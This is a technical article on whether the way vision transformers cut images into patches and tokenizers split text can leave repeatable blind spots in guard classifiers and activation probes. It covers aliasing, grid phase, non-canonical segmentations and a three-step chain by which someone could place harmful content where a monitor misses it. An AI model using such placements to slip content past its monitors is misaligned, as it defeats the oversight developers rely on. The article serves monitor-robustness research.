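# Can the way models cut images and text into pieces create blind spots in safety monitors?

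## Patches, tokens and what a safety monitor reads

A safety monitor is a learned system that scores an AI model's inputs, outputs or internal states for harmful content or intent. Developers run monitors alongside chatbots and agents, and block or review anything that scores too high. Each monitor is a neural network or a small attachment to one. Before the network processes an image or text, software cuts the image into small squares called patches and the text into short strings called tokens.

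Models cut a picture into squares by a fixed rule, regardless of what the picture shows. Moving a photograph five pixels to the left changes the pixels in nearly every square, though a person sees the same photograph. A monitor might therefore flag harmful content in one position and miss it in another. If so, someone might learn to place the content where the monitor misses it.

### How a vision transformer cuts up an image

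Most image models now in use descend from the vision transformer, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). A transformer is a network that processes a list of vectors, using a mechanism called attention to update each vector with information from all the others. To turn an image into such a list, software resizes it to a standard size and cuts it into non-overlapping square patches of P by P pixels. An image of H by W pixels gives N = HW/P² patches. For example, a 224 by 224 image with P = 16 gives 14 rows of 14 patches, or 196 in total.

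Each colour patch consists of 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. The network multiplies them by a learned matrix, the same one for every patch, to produce a vector called the patch embedding. The embeddings don't record where the patches were in the image, so the network adds to each one a second learned vector specific to that patch's place in the list. Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out that they built in the fact that images have two dimensions only when cutting images into patches and when stretching the position vectors to fit larger images. The network has to learn all other spatial relations from its training data.

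The patch grid is the fixed lattice of squares, and the grid phase is the offset in pixels between the image content and that lattice. With P = 16, if the content moves right by exactly 16 pixels, every patch lands in the next slot with its pixels intact. The same matrix embeds every slot, so the embeddings also move one slot without changing. If the content moves five pixels instead, each patch loses five columns of pixels on one side and gains five on the other, and its embedding changes unless that part of the image is uniform. There are 16 × 16 = 256 phases before the pattern repeats. In *Alias-Free ViT* (2025), Michaeli and Soudry describe patch embedding as a convolution with stride P, meaning a filter that the network evaluates only at every P-th pixel. Such coarse sampling can cause aliasing, a distortion in which different signals give the same samples.

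Position vectors also affect the output, by an amount that varies widely between models. *Learning to Look* (2026) isolates this effect by cropping images so that every remaining patch keeps exactly the same pixels, then giving the crop the positions it had before cropping. Qwen3-VL, an open model that reads images and text, combines a learned table of positions with rotary positions, which encode location by rotating the vectors that attention compares. Changing the table entries altered its image encoder's output by 67.6% of the output's size, while changing the rotary positions altered it by 3.3%. In the older Qwen2.5-VL, which has only rotary positions, the output did not change at all. Relative schemes like this remove the dependence on a patch's place in the grid, but as Michaeli and Soudry note, a shift of a few pixels can still affect the output because it changes the contents of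 the patches.

Current models keep the basic design and add steps around it. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes an open model with 14-pixel patches that merges each two-by-two block of patches into one token. A 448-pixel image therefore gives 1,024 patches but only 256 tokens, each covering 28 by 28 pixels. Claude also uses one token per 28-pixel square, according to Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes*, and OpenAI gives the size as 32-pixel squares for GPT-6 Astra. Smaller patches preserve finer detail but produce more tokens, which take more computation to process, as *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) explains.

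Resizing an image changes the size of any shift in it. Anthropic gives the example of an A4 page scanned at 1075 by 1520 pixels. Claude's preprocessing shrinks it to 924 by 1307, then pads the bottom edge to bring the height to 1316, a multiple of 28. The result is a grid of 33 × 47 = 1,551 squares. Moving the text ten pixels on the original scan moves it about 8.6 pixels on the grid. Grid phase therefore refers to the image after resizing, and it need not be a whole number of pixels.

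### How a tokenizer cuts up text

Most language models today split text with byte-pair encoding, as Zheng, Liu and colleagues note in *Broken Tokens?* (2025). Sennrich, Haddow and Birch adapted the method from data compression in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015). It builds a vocabulary from a large body of text, starting with single characters (bytes, in current models). It counts all adjacent pairs, joins the most frequent pair into a new entry, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches the size its designers want.

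Sennrich and colleagues show the procedure on four words, *low*, *lowest*, *newer* and *wider*. The first merge joins *r* to an end-of-word mark. The next two build *lo* and *low*, and the fourth builds the ending *er*. To tokenize new text, the tokenizer splits it into characters and applies the merges in the order it learned them. The word *lower*, which was not among the four, becomes *low* and *er*.

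Because the replay is deterministic, a given string always yields the same tokens. That result is the canonical segmentation. The vocabulary usually permits others, and these are non-canonical. Steger, Li and colleagues, in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026), illustrate this with a small vocabulary that holds the single letters and the entries *re*, *ol*, *ution* and *revolution*:

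| Segmentation of "revolution" | Status |
|---|---|
| revolution | canonical |
| re · v · ol · ution | non-canonical |
| r · e · v · o · l · u · t · i · o · n | non-canonical |

This toy vocabulary permits nine segmentations of the word. Real vocabularies contain many more fragments, and the number of segmentations grows exponentially with the length of the text. All segmentations of a text decode to the same string. If τ is the encoder and κ is the decoder, then κ(τ(x)) = x for any string x. The reverse does not hold, because decoding a non-canonical segmentation and encoding the result gives the canonical one.

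Users therefore have less control over where text is cut than over where an image is cut. Anyone can shift an image by any offset before uploading it, but the tokenizer splits whatever a user types into a chat window in the canonical way. Non-canonical segmentations reach a model only when someone can supply the tokens directly. A user can still move the cuts with a typo or a missing space, but this also changes the text slightly.

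### Guard classifiers and activation probes

One of the two main kinds of safety monitor is the guard classifier, a separate model that reads the text or image itself. *Shieldstral* (2026) describes one with three billion parameters. It receives a text, an image or both, along with a question in ordinary language, such as whether the content promotes violence. The safety score is exp(y) / (exp(y) + exp(n)), where y and n are the model's raw scores for the answers "yes" and "no". This gives a number between 0 and 1, and the classifier flags content that scores above 0.5.

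An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the activations of the model it monitors, which are the vectors the model computes for each token while producing an answer. In the simplest case, the probe takes the activation vector h at one layer and one token and computes σ(w·h + b), where w is a learned vector, b is a learned number, and σ is a function that maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. Some probes average over all tokens, while others use only the last one. A disturbance in one token's activation hardly changes an average over hundreds of tokens, but it can dominate the score of a probe that reads only that token.

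Probes are attractive because they are cheap to run. *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition* (2026) points out that Llama Guard 4, a classifier that judges a user's question and image together, needs a full pass through a 12-billion-parameter model for every verdict. A probe reuses activations that the monitored model already computes. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues estimate that running Claude 3.5 Haiku as a filter for Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to the cost. Their linear probes added almost nothing and performed about as well as a dedicated classifier 2% the size of the monitored model. At Google DeepMind, Kramár, Engels and colleagues report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) that their best probes matched Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted as a classifier, at less than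 a ten-thousandth of the cost. Google has since deployed such probes in Gemini.

Developers also combine the two kinds. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a linear probe screens every exchange with Claude and sends suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines the probe's score with a separate classifier's. Anthropic reports that the system adds about 1% in computation. This arrangement makes the probe's misses matter more, because an exchange that the probe doesn't flag never reaches the stronger classifier.

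A guard classifier has its own tokenizer and patch grid, which may differ from those of the model it protects. The guard's grid could therefore split content in a way that makes it hard to recognize, while the model's grid leaves it clear. A probe uses its host model's grid, but a placement that hides content from the probe may still leave the model able to act on it, because the probe reads one layer and sometimes one token, while the model can use everything it has computed.

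### Thresholds and detection rates

Both kinds of monitor produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which an item is flagged. A lower threshold catches more harmful items but also flags more harmless ones. The chosen threshold and its two error rates, for missed harmful items and flagged harmless ones, make up the monitor's operating point. To compare monitors fairly, researchers often fix one of the rates. For example, the detection rate at 1% false alarms is the share of harmful items a monitor flags when its threshold is set to flag 1% of harmless ones.

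David, Fomin and LeVi use this measure in *Latent Undertow* (2026) to study a probe that looks for malicious prompts. On clean text, the probe detected 97.4% of them at a 1% false alarm rate and 99.5% at a 5% rate. Even a 1% rate means 10,000 wrong flags in every million harmless messages, which is a lot for a busy service. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report that their system flagged only 0.05% of real traffic. The trade-off between detection and false alarms persists in current products. Anthropic acknowledged in 2026 that a stricter classifier on Claude Fable 5 flags harmless requests more often during routine coding.

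A strict limit on false alarms requires a higher threshold, which leaves more harmful items only just above it. A small drop in score is then enough for the monitor to miss them. An effect that looks negligible in a monitor's overall accuracy can therefore matter at the threshold developers use.

### What counts as a grid blind spot

A grid blind spot is a repeatable miss that depends on where content falls on the grid rather than on what the content is. In images, you can look for one by sliding the same content across the grid at a fixed size and tracking the monitor's score. For text, the nearest equivalent is to keep the string and change its segmentation. Monitors also miss things for other reasons, and those misses are easy to blame on the grid.

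Some misses are ordinary error. The probe in *Latent Undertow* missed 26 of every 1,000 malicious prompts even with no typos or other disturbance added. If a monitor misses an item wherever it sits on the patch grid, the grid is not the cause. A single case where moving an item turns a detection into a miss doesn't prove much either, because an item that scores just above the threshold may fall below it after almost any change, even a slight change in brightness. The evidence is stronger when the same placement repeatedly produces misses across different items.

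Unfamiliar content causes larger failures. When David and colleagues tested probes on whole datasets left out of training, the probability that a malicious prompt scored above a harmless one fell from 0.998 to between 0.81 and 0.92, depending on the type of probe. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones. Sliding or re-cutting such content would not fix these failures, though training on more of it might.

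Some content is also too small for a model to resolve. Gemma 4, an open model from Google, has a budget of 70 to 1,120 tokens per image. Google's *Vision understanding* explains that software shrinks the image to fit the budget and that the model averages each block of three by three patches into one token, so a low budget loses detail. OpenAI advises developers to enlarge small text. If shrinking erases the letters, the model cannot read them wherever they sit in the image. But strokes about as thin as a pixel may survive in some positions and vanish in others, so at that scale both size and placement matter.

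### Three links in a chain

The hypothesis that someone could exploit grid blind spots needs three things to be true:

1. The features that a network computes depend on where the content falls on the grid.
2. That dependence reaches the monitor's decision, so that a harmful item drops below the threshold.
3. Someone can predict or search for a placement that fails, and the content keeps its meaning there.

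Each can be true without the next. If a shift changes the activation from h to h′, a linear probe's score, before σ is applied, changes by w·(h′ − h). A large change at right angles to w therefore doesn't affect the decision, while a small change along w can flip it for an item near the threshold. Measuring how far features move is therefore not enough to show that a monitor fails.

Different kinds of evidence bear on different links. Sampling theory and measurements of activations concern the features. Experiments on ordinary image classifiers and language models also show whether final answers change, but those answers name objects in photographs or solve exam questions, so the results apply to monitors only by analogy. Tests of monitors measure missed detections directly. Most such experiments use random or accidental changes, which give an average failure rate, but an attacker needs only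 one placement that works. How hard it is to find one depends on how many there are, whether they are the same from one item to the next, and how much the attacker can learn about the monitor's scores. If the first two links hold and the third does not, the monitor has a reliability problem, because it will miss some harmful content by accident, but nobody can rely on it to miss a particular item.

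## What sampling theory predicts for images cut into patches

Patch embedding evaluates its filters only at every P-th pixel, so it is a form of sampling. Engineers worked out decades ago when sampling preserves a signal and when it distorts one. Their theory therefore predicts, without experiments, much of how a network's features change when an image shifts.

A computation is shift-equivariant if moving its input moves its output by the same amount, and shift-invariant if moving its input leaves its output unchanged. A safety monitor's verdict should be shift-invariant, because moving harmful content five pixels to the left doesn't make it less harmful.

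### The sampling theorem and aliasing

Any signal, such as a sound or a row of pixels, is a sum of waves of different frequencies. By the sampling theorem, evenly spaced samples determine the whole signal if there are more than two samples for every cycle of its fastest wave. In symbols, let f_max be the highest frequency in a signal z(t), T the step between samples, and f_s = 1/T the sampling rate. If f_s > 2·f_max, then

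z(t) = Σₙ z(nT) · sinc((t − nT)/T), where sinc(u) = sin(πu)/(πu).

Each sample contributes one copy of a fixed bump, scaled by the sample's value. The copies add up to the original signal, even between the samples. The limit on the signal's frequencies, f_s/2, is called the Nyquist frequency.

Waves above that limit appear in the samples as slower waves, an effect called aliasing. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, give the rule for finding the slower frequency. It is the remainder when the original frequency is divided by the sampling rate, minus the sampling rate if that remainder is more than half of it. With ten samples across a picture, a wave of nine cycles leaves a remainder of 9, and 9 − 10 = −1, so the samples look like a single cycle running backwards. Wheels in films seem to spin backwards for the same reason, as Zhang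 (2019) points out in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*.

Aliased waves also move by the wrong amount when the picture moves. In the ten-sample example, a slight move to the right makes the single cycle in the samples move nine times as far to the left. Gruver and colleagues prove a formula for how badly aliasing breaks equivariance. For a small shift v in one direction, the error is

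(2πv)² · Σₙ Hₙ² · (Alias(n) − n)²,

where Hₙ is the strength of the wave with frequency n and Alias(n) is the frequency it appears to have in the samples. Waves below the Nyquist frequency keep their true frequency and add nothing. Fine, strong detail adds the most.

### Which half of the signal survives

Keeping every second value of the signal 1, 0, 1, 0, starting with the first, gives 1, 1. If the signal moves one place to the right, with the last value wrapping round to the front, it becomes 0, 1, 0, 1, and the same sampling gives 0, 0. If 1 is white and 0 is black, the same stripes look solid white in the first case and solid black in the second. The pattern repeats every two places and the samples are also two places apart, so the wave's frequency equals the sampling rate. Its alias therefore has frequency zero, which makes it a constant whose level depends on where the samples fall.

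The two possible results are the signal's polyphase components:

y₀(n) = x(2n) and y₁(n) = x(2n + 1).

The values of x at even places, y₀, and those at odd places, y₁, together make up the whole signal. Ordinary downsampling always keeps y₀ and discards y₁, whatever the signal looks like. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (Chaman and Dokmanić, 2020) attributes the loss of shift invariance to this fixed choice. Shifting the signal by one place moves the values that were in y₁ to the even places, so the network keeps the values it previously discarded.

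The Fourier expressions show how much the two halves can differ. If S is the sum of all the values and A is the alternating sum x(0) − x(1) + x(2) − x(3) and so on, then the values in y₀ add up to (S + A)/2 and those in y₁ add up to (S − A)/2. For the signal 1, 0, 1, 0, both S and A equal 2, so the totals are 2 and 0. The totals are equal only if A is zero, which means the signal has no component that switches sign at every sample.

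An image sampled at every s-th pixel in both directions has s² polyphase components. For 16-pixel patches, there are 256, one for each whole-pixel offset of the patch grid.

### When the total stays the same

Before transformers, most image models were convolutional networks, which slide small filters over the picture and record the responses in a grid called a feature map. If the network evaluates a filter at every pixel, moving the picture moves the map with it. Many such networks end with global pooling, which sums or averages each map regardless of where the responses are. The output should therefore stay the same when the picture moves, a property called shift invariance. In the 1980s Kunihiko Fukushima claimed this property for the neocognitron, the ancestor of these networks.

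Later networks lost it because they use strides: they evaluate filters only at every second or fourth pixel to save computation. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, worked out what a strided network would need in order to keep it. Let r(x) be a filter's response at location x, and let xᵢ be the locations on the sampling grid. They call the response "shiftable" if the values on the grid are enough to fill in all the others:

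r(x) = Σᵢ B(x − xᵢ) · r(xᵢ),

where B is a fixed interpolation bump, like the sinc function above. By the sampling theorem, this holds when the grid is fine enough for the highest frequency in r. Summing over all locations then gives

Σₓ r(x) = Σᵢ r(xᵢ) · Σₓ B(x − xᵢ) = K · Σᵢ r(xᵢ),

because the bump has the same total K wherever it sits. The left side does not change when the picture moves, so the total on the right, which is what global pooling computes, cannot change either.

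A detector that responds only when some part of an object is exactly at its centre fails this condition. Azulay and Weiss point out that with a stride of two, it responds when the part is on an even pixel but not an odd one, so the total jumps between one and zero. When the object shifts, a detector with a broader response loses some activity at one grid location and gains as much at the next, so its total stays the same. Ordinary training doesn't require detectors to be broad, and strides multiply from layer to layer. In InceptionResNetV2, a well-known convolutional network, they multiply to 60, so only one shift in 60², or 3,600, is certain to leave the output unchanged.

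When features are shiftable, shifting the image preserves their total but can change the individual values. *Truly Shift-Equivariant Convolutional Neural Networks with Adaptive Polyphase Upsampling* (Chaman and Dokmanić, 2021) shows this for a signal with all its high frequencies removed. At a stride of two, a one-pixel shift moves the signal by half a step on the coarse grid, so shifting the old samples by whole steps cannot reproduce the new ones. Shiftable features could therefore help an activation probe that averages over all image tokens, but not one that reads a single token.

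### Blurring first, and what nonlinearities do to it

The textbook way to prevent aliasing is to blur a signal before sampling it, which removes the waves that the samples cannot represent. Zhang showed how to add this blur to existing networks. Many of them use max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small window. This is equivalent to taking the maximum at every position and then discarding most of the results, and Zhang adds a blur between those two steps.

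His example is the signal 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. Max-pooling in windows of two gives 0, 1, 0, 1, but after a shift of one place it gives 1, 1, 1, 1. With a blur that weights neighbouring values 1, 2, 1 and divides by four, the result is 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 before the shift and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 after it. The shift changes the total from 2 to 4 without the blur, but the total stays at 3 with it.

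In a purely linear network, enough blurring would settle the matter, because linear steps cannot bring back frequencies that the blur removed. Real networks apply a nonlinear function after most filters, often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Azulay and Weiss give an example with a single spike in two neighbouring positions, a blur with weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, and a ReLU that first subtracts 5:

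| Step | Spike at fourth place | Spike at third place |
|---|---|---|
| After the blur | 0, 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0 | 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0, 0 |
| Every second value | 0, 4, 4, 0 (total 8) | 1, 6, 1, 0 (total 8) |
| After subtracting 5 and applying the ReLU | 0, 0, 0, 0 (total 0) | 0, 1, 0, 0 (total 1) |

The blur worked, giving the two versions equal totals. The threshold then removed one version entirely and let part of the other through. (Their table has 6 where this one has 1, because this one subtracts 5. The totals differ either way.)

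The theorem in Chaman and Dokmanić's first paper covers some nonlinearities that preserve the guarantee. Under the theorem, if two versions of a signal come from proper blurring and sampling, raising every value to a whole-number power keeps their totals equal, and the same goes for polynomials, which are sums of such powers. This always works for squares, but for cubes and higher powers the signal has to be smoother than the theorem requires. For example, the wave cos(2πn/3) has the values 1, −½, −½, whose cubes add up to ¾. Half a step away, its values are ½, ½, −1, and their cubes add up to −¾.

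For the ReLU, they work through a single cosine wave with N pixels per cycle, sampled at every second pixel, and compare it with a copy shifted by one pixel before sampling. Before the ReLU, the samples in each version add up to zero. After it, their totals over one cycle are cot(2π/N) and 1/sin(2π/N). At N = 16 these are 2.41 and 2.61, a difference of about 8%. The totals differ because the samples fall at slightly different points around the zero crossings, so the ReLU keeps one more sample in one version than in the other. At N = 64 the difference falls to about half a percent. How much a nonlinearity disrupts shift invariance therefore depends on how smooth the features are compared with the sampling grid.

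Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry (2023), in *Alias-Free Convnets*, explain the same problem in terms of frequencies. A polynomial of degree d raises the highest frequency in a signal by a factor of at most d, so a network can represent the new frequencies by temporarily using a finer grid. The sharp corner of the ReLU creates frequencies with no upper limit, so no finite grid can represent them all. The GELU, a smoother function common in transformers, has the same problem in principle, but the leftover aliasing may be slight in practice. Michaeli and Soudry kept the GELU in a transformer they built to resist shifts and found that it did little harm.

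### Where a vision transformer depends on position

In *Reviving Shift Equivariance in Vision Transformers*, Ding, Soselia and colleagues (2023) found three transformer components that break shift equivariance: the patch embedding, the position encoding, and, in some variants, attention over a reduced set of tokens.

In patch embedding, each column of the embedding matrix acts as a filter P pixels wide, and the network keeps the filter's response at one location per patch. With P = 16, the Nyquist frequency is one cycle per 32 pixels, or seven cycles across a 224-pixel image. Print, fabric, faces in a crowd and most other detail contain much higher frequencies. *Making Vision Transformers Truly Shift-Equivariant* (Rojas-Gomez, Lim and colleagues, 2023) proves that a one-dimensional signal cut into patches of length L has exactly L token representations, one for each offset of the patch grid.

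Blurring is a poor remedy here. The patch embedding comes before any nonlinearity, so blurring its output before sampling has the same effect as blurring the image itself, as Michaeli and colleagues note about a convolutional network with a similar first layer. To satisfy the sampling theorem at a stride of 16, the blur would have to leave about as much detail as a thumbnail of 14 by 14 pixels, too little for anyone to read a sentence or recognize a weapon. Michaeli and Soudry avoid this by shrinking the image in several smaller steps, but the standard vision transformer shrinks it in a single large step.

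Shifting an image by exactly 16 pixels leaves its patch embeddings unchanged, but a model with absolute position encoding then adds a different position vector to each one, so the features still change. Grid-phase effects, which come from the patch embedding, repeat every 16 pixels, while the effects of absolute position need not repeat. A miss that returns each time the content moves by one patch width therefore suggests a problem in the patch embedding, and one confined to a corner of the image suggests that the position encoding or the edge of the picture is responsible.

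The literature seems to disagree about relative position encodings, which depend only on the distance between two tokens. Michaeli and Soudry describe them as equivariant to shifts by whole tokens, while Ding and colleagues list a popular relative scheme among the causes of failure. The disagreement seems to come from what happens at the image's edges. Proofs in this field usually assume circular shifts, in which content that leaves on one side returns on the other. Rojas-Gomez and colleagues show that this can change the distance between tokens. In a row of four, two neighbours can end up in the last and first slots, three steps apart. Real pictures don't wrap around, so content that stays inside the frame keeps its relative distances.

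**Attention over subsampled tokens.** Comparing every token with every other takes a lot of computation, so some designs compare fewer. The Swin transformer groups tokens into windows and lets each token attend only within its own window. Twins, another variant, adds attention in which every token attends to a smaller set produced by a further strided convolution. Both impose a second, coarser grid on top of the patches. If a picture moves by one patch, the patches are unchanged, but some tokens have different neighbours in their windows. The plain vision transformer has no second grid, and its attention treats tokens as an unordered set, so if they all move by one slot, the outputs do too.

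Merging patches coarsens the grid in a similar way. Rojas-Gomez and colleagues show that patch merging in Swin is another strided convolution. The contents of Muse Glimmer 30B's merged tokens therefore repeat only when the picture moves by 28 pixels. Gemma 4's averaging step includes a crude blur because it weights all the values in a block equally before keeping one result.

Ding and colleagues treat full attention, normalization and the layers that process each token separately as harmless, which is correct for shifts by whole patches. Michaeli and Soudry identify problems with all three for smaller shifts. Normalization rescales each token by a different number. The GELU in the per-token layers creates new frequencies, and so does the exponential function that attention uses to turn comparisons between tokens into weights. The measurements of Gruver and colleagues are consistent with this.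 They used 100 photographs to measure how much each layer contributed to the translation error of trained networks. In vision transformers, the patch embedding was the largest single source, and the rest of the error was spread evenly over normalization, attention and the per-token layers.

### Does the patch embedding lose anything?

Sampling destroyed half of the values in the 1, 0, 1, 0 example, but patch embedding can preserve all of them. The base-size vision transformer turns the 768 numbers in each colour patch into an embedding that also has 768 numbers. A 224 × 224-pixel image therefore has 150,528 numbers both before embedding (224 × 224 × 3) and after it (196 patches × 768). If the learned matrix is invertible, anyone who has the embeddings and the matrix can reconstruct every pixel.

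This is compatible with aliasing because the sampling theorem, as stated above, concerns a single list of samples. The embedding consists of 768 lists, each from a different filter, which together can determine the image even though each one is far too coarse to do so alone. In the small example, cutting 1, 0, 1, 0 into patches of two gives (1, 0) and (1, 0). After a shift of one place, the patches are (0, 1) and (0, 1). Both polyphase components are present in each case, but their coordinates are swapped. On their own, the samples 1, 1 could have come from a plain white image and 0, 0 from a plain black one, but the patches still show the stripes.

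Cutting an image into patches is therefore only partly comparable to ordinary downsampling. The grid changes how the network encodes the content but does not necessarily erase it. Many wavelet transforms similarly allow exact reconstruction, even though their coefficients change in complicated ways when the image shifts.

Comparing the size of a patch with the size of its embedding shows only that the information can survive. A trained matrix may shrink some patterns so much that later layers cannot use them, and nothing in training forces the matrix to be invertible. The small-size vision transformer has embeddings of 384 numbers for the same 768-number patches, so it has to drop some information. Patches of 14 pixels hold only 588 numbers, which fit easily into an embedding of 768. Later merging or averaging can also discard information that the embedding preserved. For example, Gemma 4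 averages nine vectors into one of the same width, which cannot hold all the information in the nine.

A shift can also spread information across patches. A letter that fits inside one patch at one grid phase may straddle four at another. All its pixels are still in the embeddings, but no single token contains the whole letter, so the network has to use attention to put it back together.

### Why changed features need not mean a changed verdict

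Suppose a monitor has to detect stripes using patches of two pixels. Stripes appear as (1, 0) or (0, 1), depending on their phase, and plain grey appears as (½, ½). A linear score with weights (1, 0) gives these patches 1, 0 and ½ respectively. It detects stripes at one phase but rates them below grey at the other, which is a grid blind spot. A linear score with weights (1, 1) gives all three patches 1, so it is shift-invariant but can't distinguish stripes from grey. The nonlinear score ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a), where a and b are the two pixel values, gives 1 for stripes at either phase and 0 for grey.

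So one monitor can have a blind spot while another that reads the same embeddings does not. The nonlinearity that invalidated the guarantee for pooling also makes a correct detector possible. But that detector needed a separate unit for each phase, and the architecture doesn't supply such units automatically. A network with 16-pixel patches has 256 whole-pixel phases. Neighbouring phases often look alike, especially for broad shapes, which makes these easier to handle than thin strokes.

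Sampling theory predicts that features will vary with grid phase, most of all for detail finer than about two patch widths per cycle. It also predicts that the contribution of patch contents will repeat each time the image shifts by one patch width. It doesn't predict that a trained classifier will make mistakes. Training usually includes randomly cropped images, which expose the network to similar patterns at many phases, so it can learn to treat them alike.

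Many networks learn this to a considerable degree. Gruver and colleagues measured 410 image classifiers and found that vision transformers, despite the coarse sampling in their first layer, were about as equivariant to small shifts as convolutional networks of equal accuracy. Larger models and better training reduced equivariance error more than adding a blur did. The learned equivariance was weaker on images unlike the training data, such as medical scans, and architecture made little difference to that gap. A monitor may therefore handle shifts well for kinds of harmful image that were common in its training data and poorly for kinds that were rare.

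## How far the theory carries over to text

The part of the image theory about invariance applies to text almost unchanged, but the part about sampling and frequencies does not apply.

### The set of segmentations

Gastaldi, Terilla and colleagues (2024), in *The Foundations of Tokenization*, call a tokenizer exact if κ(τ(x)) = x for every string x, where τ is the encoder and κ the decoder. Byte-pair encoding is exact, but the software around it may lowercase the text or strip accents first. Different strings can then get the same tokens, so no decoder can reliably recover what the user typed.

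The decoder turns each token into its characters and joins the results. The segmentations of a string x are all the token sequences that decode to it:

S(x) = {v : κ(v) = x}.

Gastaldi and colleagues show that this set is finite as long as no token decodes to the empty string, because a sequence then has at most as many tokens as x has characters. Counting the possible cuts gives a sharper limit. A string of n characters has n − 1 gaps between neighbouring characters, and a segmentation either cuts at a gap or doesn't. There are therefore at most 2^(n−1) segmentations. (In tokenizers that start from bytes, n counts bytes.)

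The word *revolution* has ten letters, so it has at most 512 segmentations. A vocabulary permits all of them only if it contains every fragment of the word, and the toy vocabulary described earlier permits only nine. Still, the number of segmentations grows exponentially with the length of the string, even when all the tokens are short. A vocabulary with every one-letter and two-letter string permits 89 segmentations of *revolution* and more than 165 million of a forty-letter string.

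An image cut into 16-pixel patches has 256 whole-pixel phases regardless of its size, so a tester can try them all. A paragraph has too many segmentations for that, so testers have to sample, which is easier than one might expect from the number of segmentations. Steger and colleagues sample uniformly from a diagram that compactly stores all the segmentations of a text. This takes work proportional to the length of the text times the size of the vocabulary.

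### The invariance a monitor would need

Let s(v) be the score that a monitor gives to a token sequence v. To have no blind spots that depend on segmentation, the monitor needs

s(v) = s(v′) for all v and v′ in S(x).

In other words, the score may depend on the tokens only through the text they spell.

A developer can guarantee this by decoding the tokens and re-encoding the text before scoring it, since every member of S(x) then becomes τ(x). A guard classifier that receives its input as text already has this guarantee, but an activation probe doesn't, because its activations come from whatever tokens the host model processed.

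Training on canonical segmentations alone does not enforce the property. Two monitors that agree on every canonical sequence do equally well in training, even if one of them rates every non-canonical sequence harmless. Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* that non-canonical sequences never occur in the training data, however large it is. Image models have less of this problem because their training usually includes random crops.

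The embedding step also differs between images and text. A vision transformer multiplies every patch by the same matrix, so if a soft edge moves slightly within a patch, the embedding changes only slightly. A language model instead looks up a separate learned vector for each token. Nothing in the architecture relates the vector for *revolution* to the vectors for *re*, *v*, *ol* and *ution*, so the network has to learn the connection. Zheng and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models learn much of it, but training doesn't guarantee that they will.

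### An irregular grid without frequencies

The patch grid is the same for every image, but where a tokenizer cuts a text depends on the words in it. Tokenizers tend to keep common words whole and split rarer ones. GPT-2's tokenizer, for example, keeps *the* whole but splits *thx* into *th* and *x*. According to *Formalizing BPE Tokenization* (Berglund and van der Merwe, 2023), it also keeps every word of "taking a ride on a boat" whole but splits *aboard* into *ab* and *oard*, and *vessel* into *ves* and *sel*.

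Text therefore generally has no grid phase. If you move a sentence further down a document, its words usually keep the same tokens, and only their positions change.

Long numbers are an exception, because Llama 3.1's tokenizer cuts them on a regular grid with a period of three digits. As Zheng and colleagues describe, it groups digits in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes 100, 000 and 0. Adding one digit at the front shifts every cut by one place relative to the original digits, and adding three puts the cuts between the same original digits as before.

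The sampling theorem has no counterpart for text. It applies to signals that can be added and scaled, such as brightness, where grey lies halfway between black and white. Token numbers are only labels. In GPT-2's vocabulary, *t* is number 83 and *the* is number 1169, but token 626, halfway between them, is not a blend of the two. A string is not a sum of waves, so it has no highest frequency and no Nyquist limit, and there is nothing to blur before cutting it up. The predictions for images that fine detail suffers most and that the effects repeat at a fixed distance therefore have no basis for text.

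The point about information does survive: as with an invertible patch embedding, cutting the content differently erases none of it.

### How far an edit can reach

Inserting one character into a text can move cuts elsewhere, because each merge depends on the neighbouring pieces. Berglund and van der Merwe prove a limit on this for "proper" merge lists, in which earlier rules build every multi-character piece that a later rule joins. Lists learned from a body of text are proper.

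Suppose the list D has |D| rules and the longest token has L characters. Appending any text to a string changes at most the last |D| tokens of the original segmentation. These tokens cover at most |D| × L characters, no matter how long the string is. The same limit applies to the text before an insertion, since everything from the insertion onwards counts as appended text.

The proof applies the rules in order of priority. The first rule may merge something across the old end of the string, which disturbs only the last token. The second rule may then use the disturbed piece to reach one token further back, and each later rule can extend the damage by one more token at most. A list with four rules shows how this can happen:

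1. d + e → de
2. c + de → cde
3. b + cde → bcde
4. a + bcde → abcde

On its own, *abcd* stays as four single letters. Adding an *e* collapses the whole string into one token.

For real tokenizers, the limit is too loose to be much use. GPT-2 has about 50,000 merge rules, so the theorem guarantees only that tokens more than 50,000 places before the edit stay the same. Berglund and van der Merwe acknowledge this, noting that the worst case needs a long chain of rules that each interfere with the next.

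*Incremental BPE Tokenization* (Jiang and Gong, 2026) gives an exact way to check which opening tokens of a particular text are final, meaning that no later text can change them. Whatever comes next, the first token to extend past the current end must start within one maximum token length of that end. The tokens before that one are the canonical segmentation of the text up to its starting point. The check therefore segments the text up to each possible starting point, and the opening tokens that all the results share are final.

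The old and new segmentations usually match again at some point after the edit. Berglund and van der Merwe show that canonical segmentations can be spliced wherever they share a token. So once the two segmentations have the same token in the same place after the edit, they agree on everything after that token.

However, this isn't guaranteed to happen soon. With the single rule a + a, the string *aaaa* becomes *aa* and *aa*. Adding an *a* at the front gives *aa*, *aa* and *a*, which moves every cut relative to the original letters, however long the run is. Berglund and van der Merwe analyse another merge list, although not a proper one, in which adding a *c* before *abcabcabc* changes the tokens from *abc*, *abc*, *abc* to *cab*, *cab*, *cab*, *c*. They expect such long-range changes to be rare in practice.

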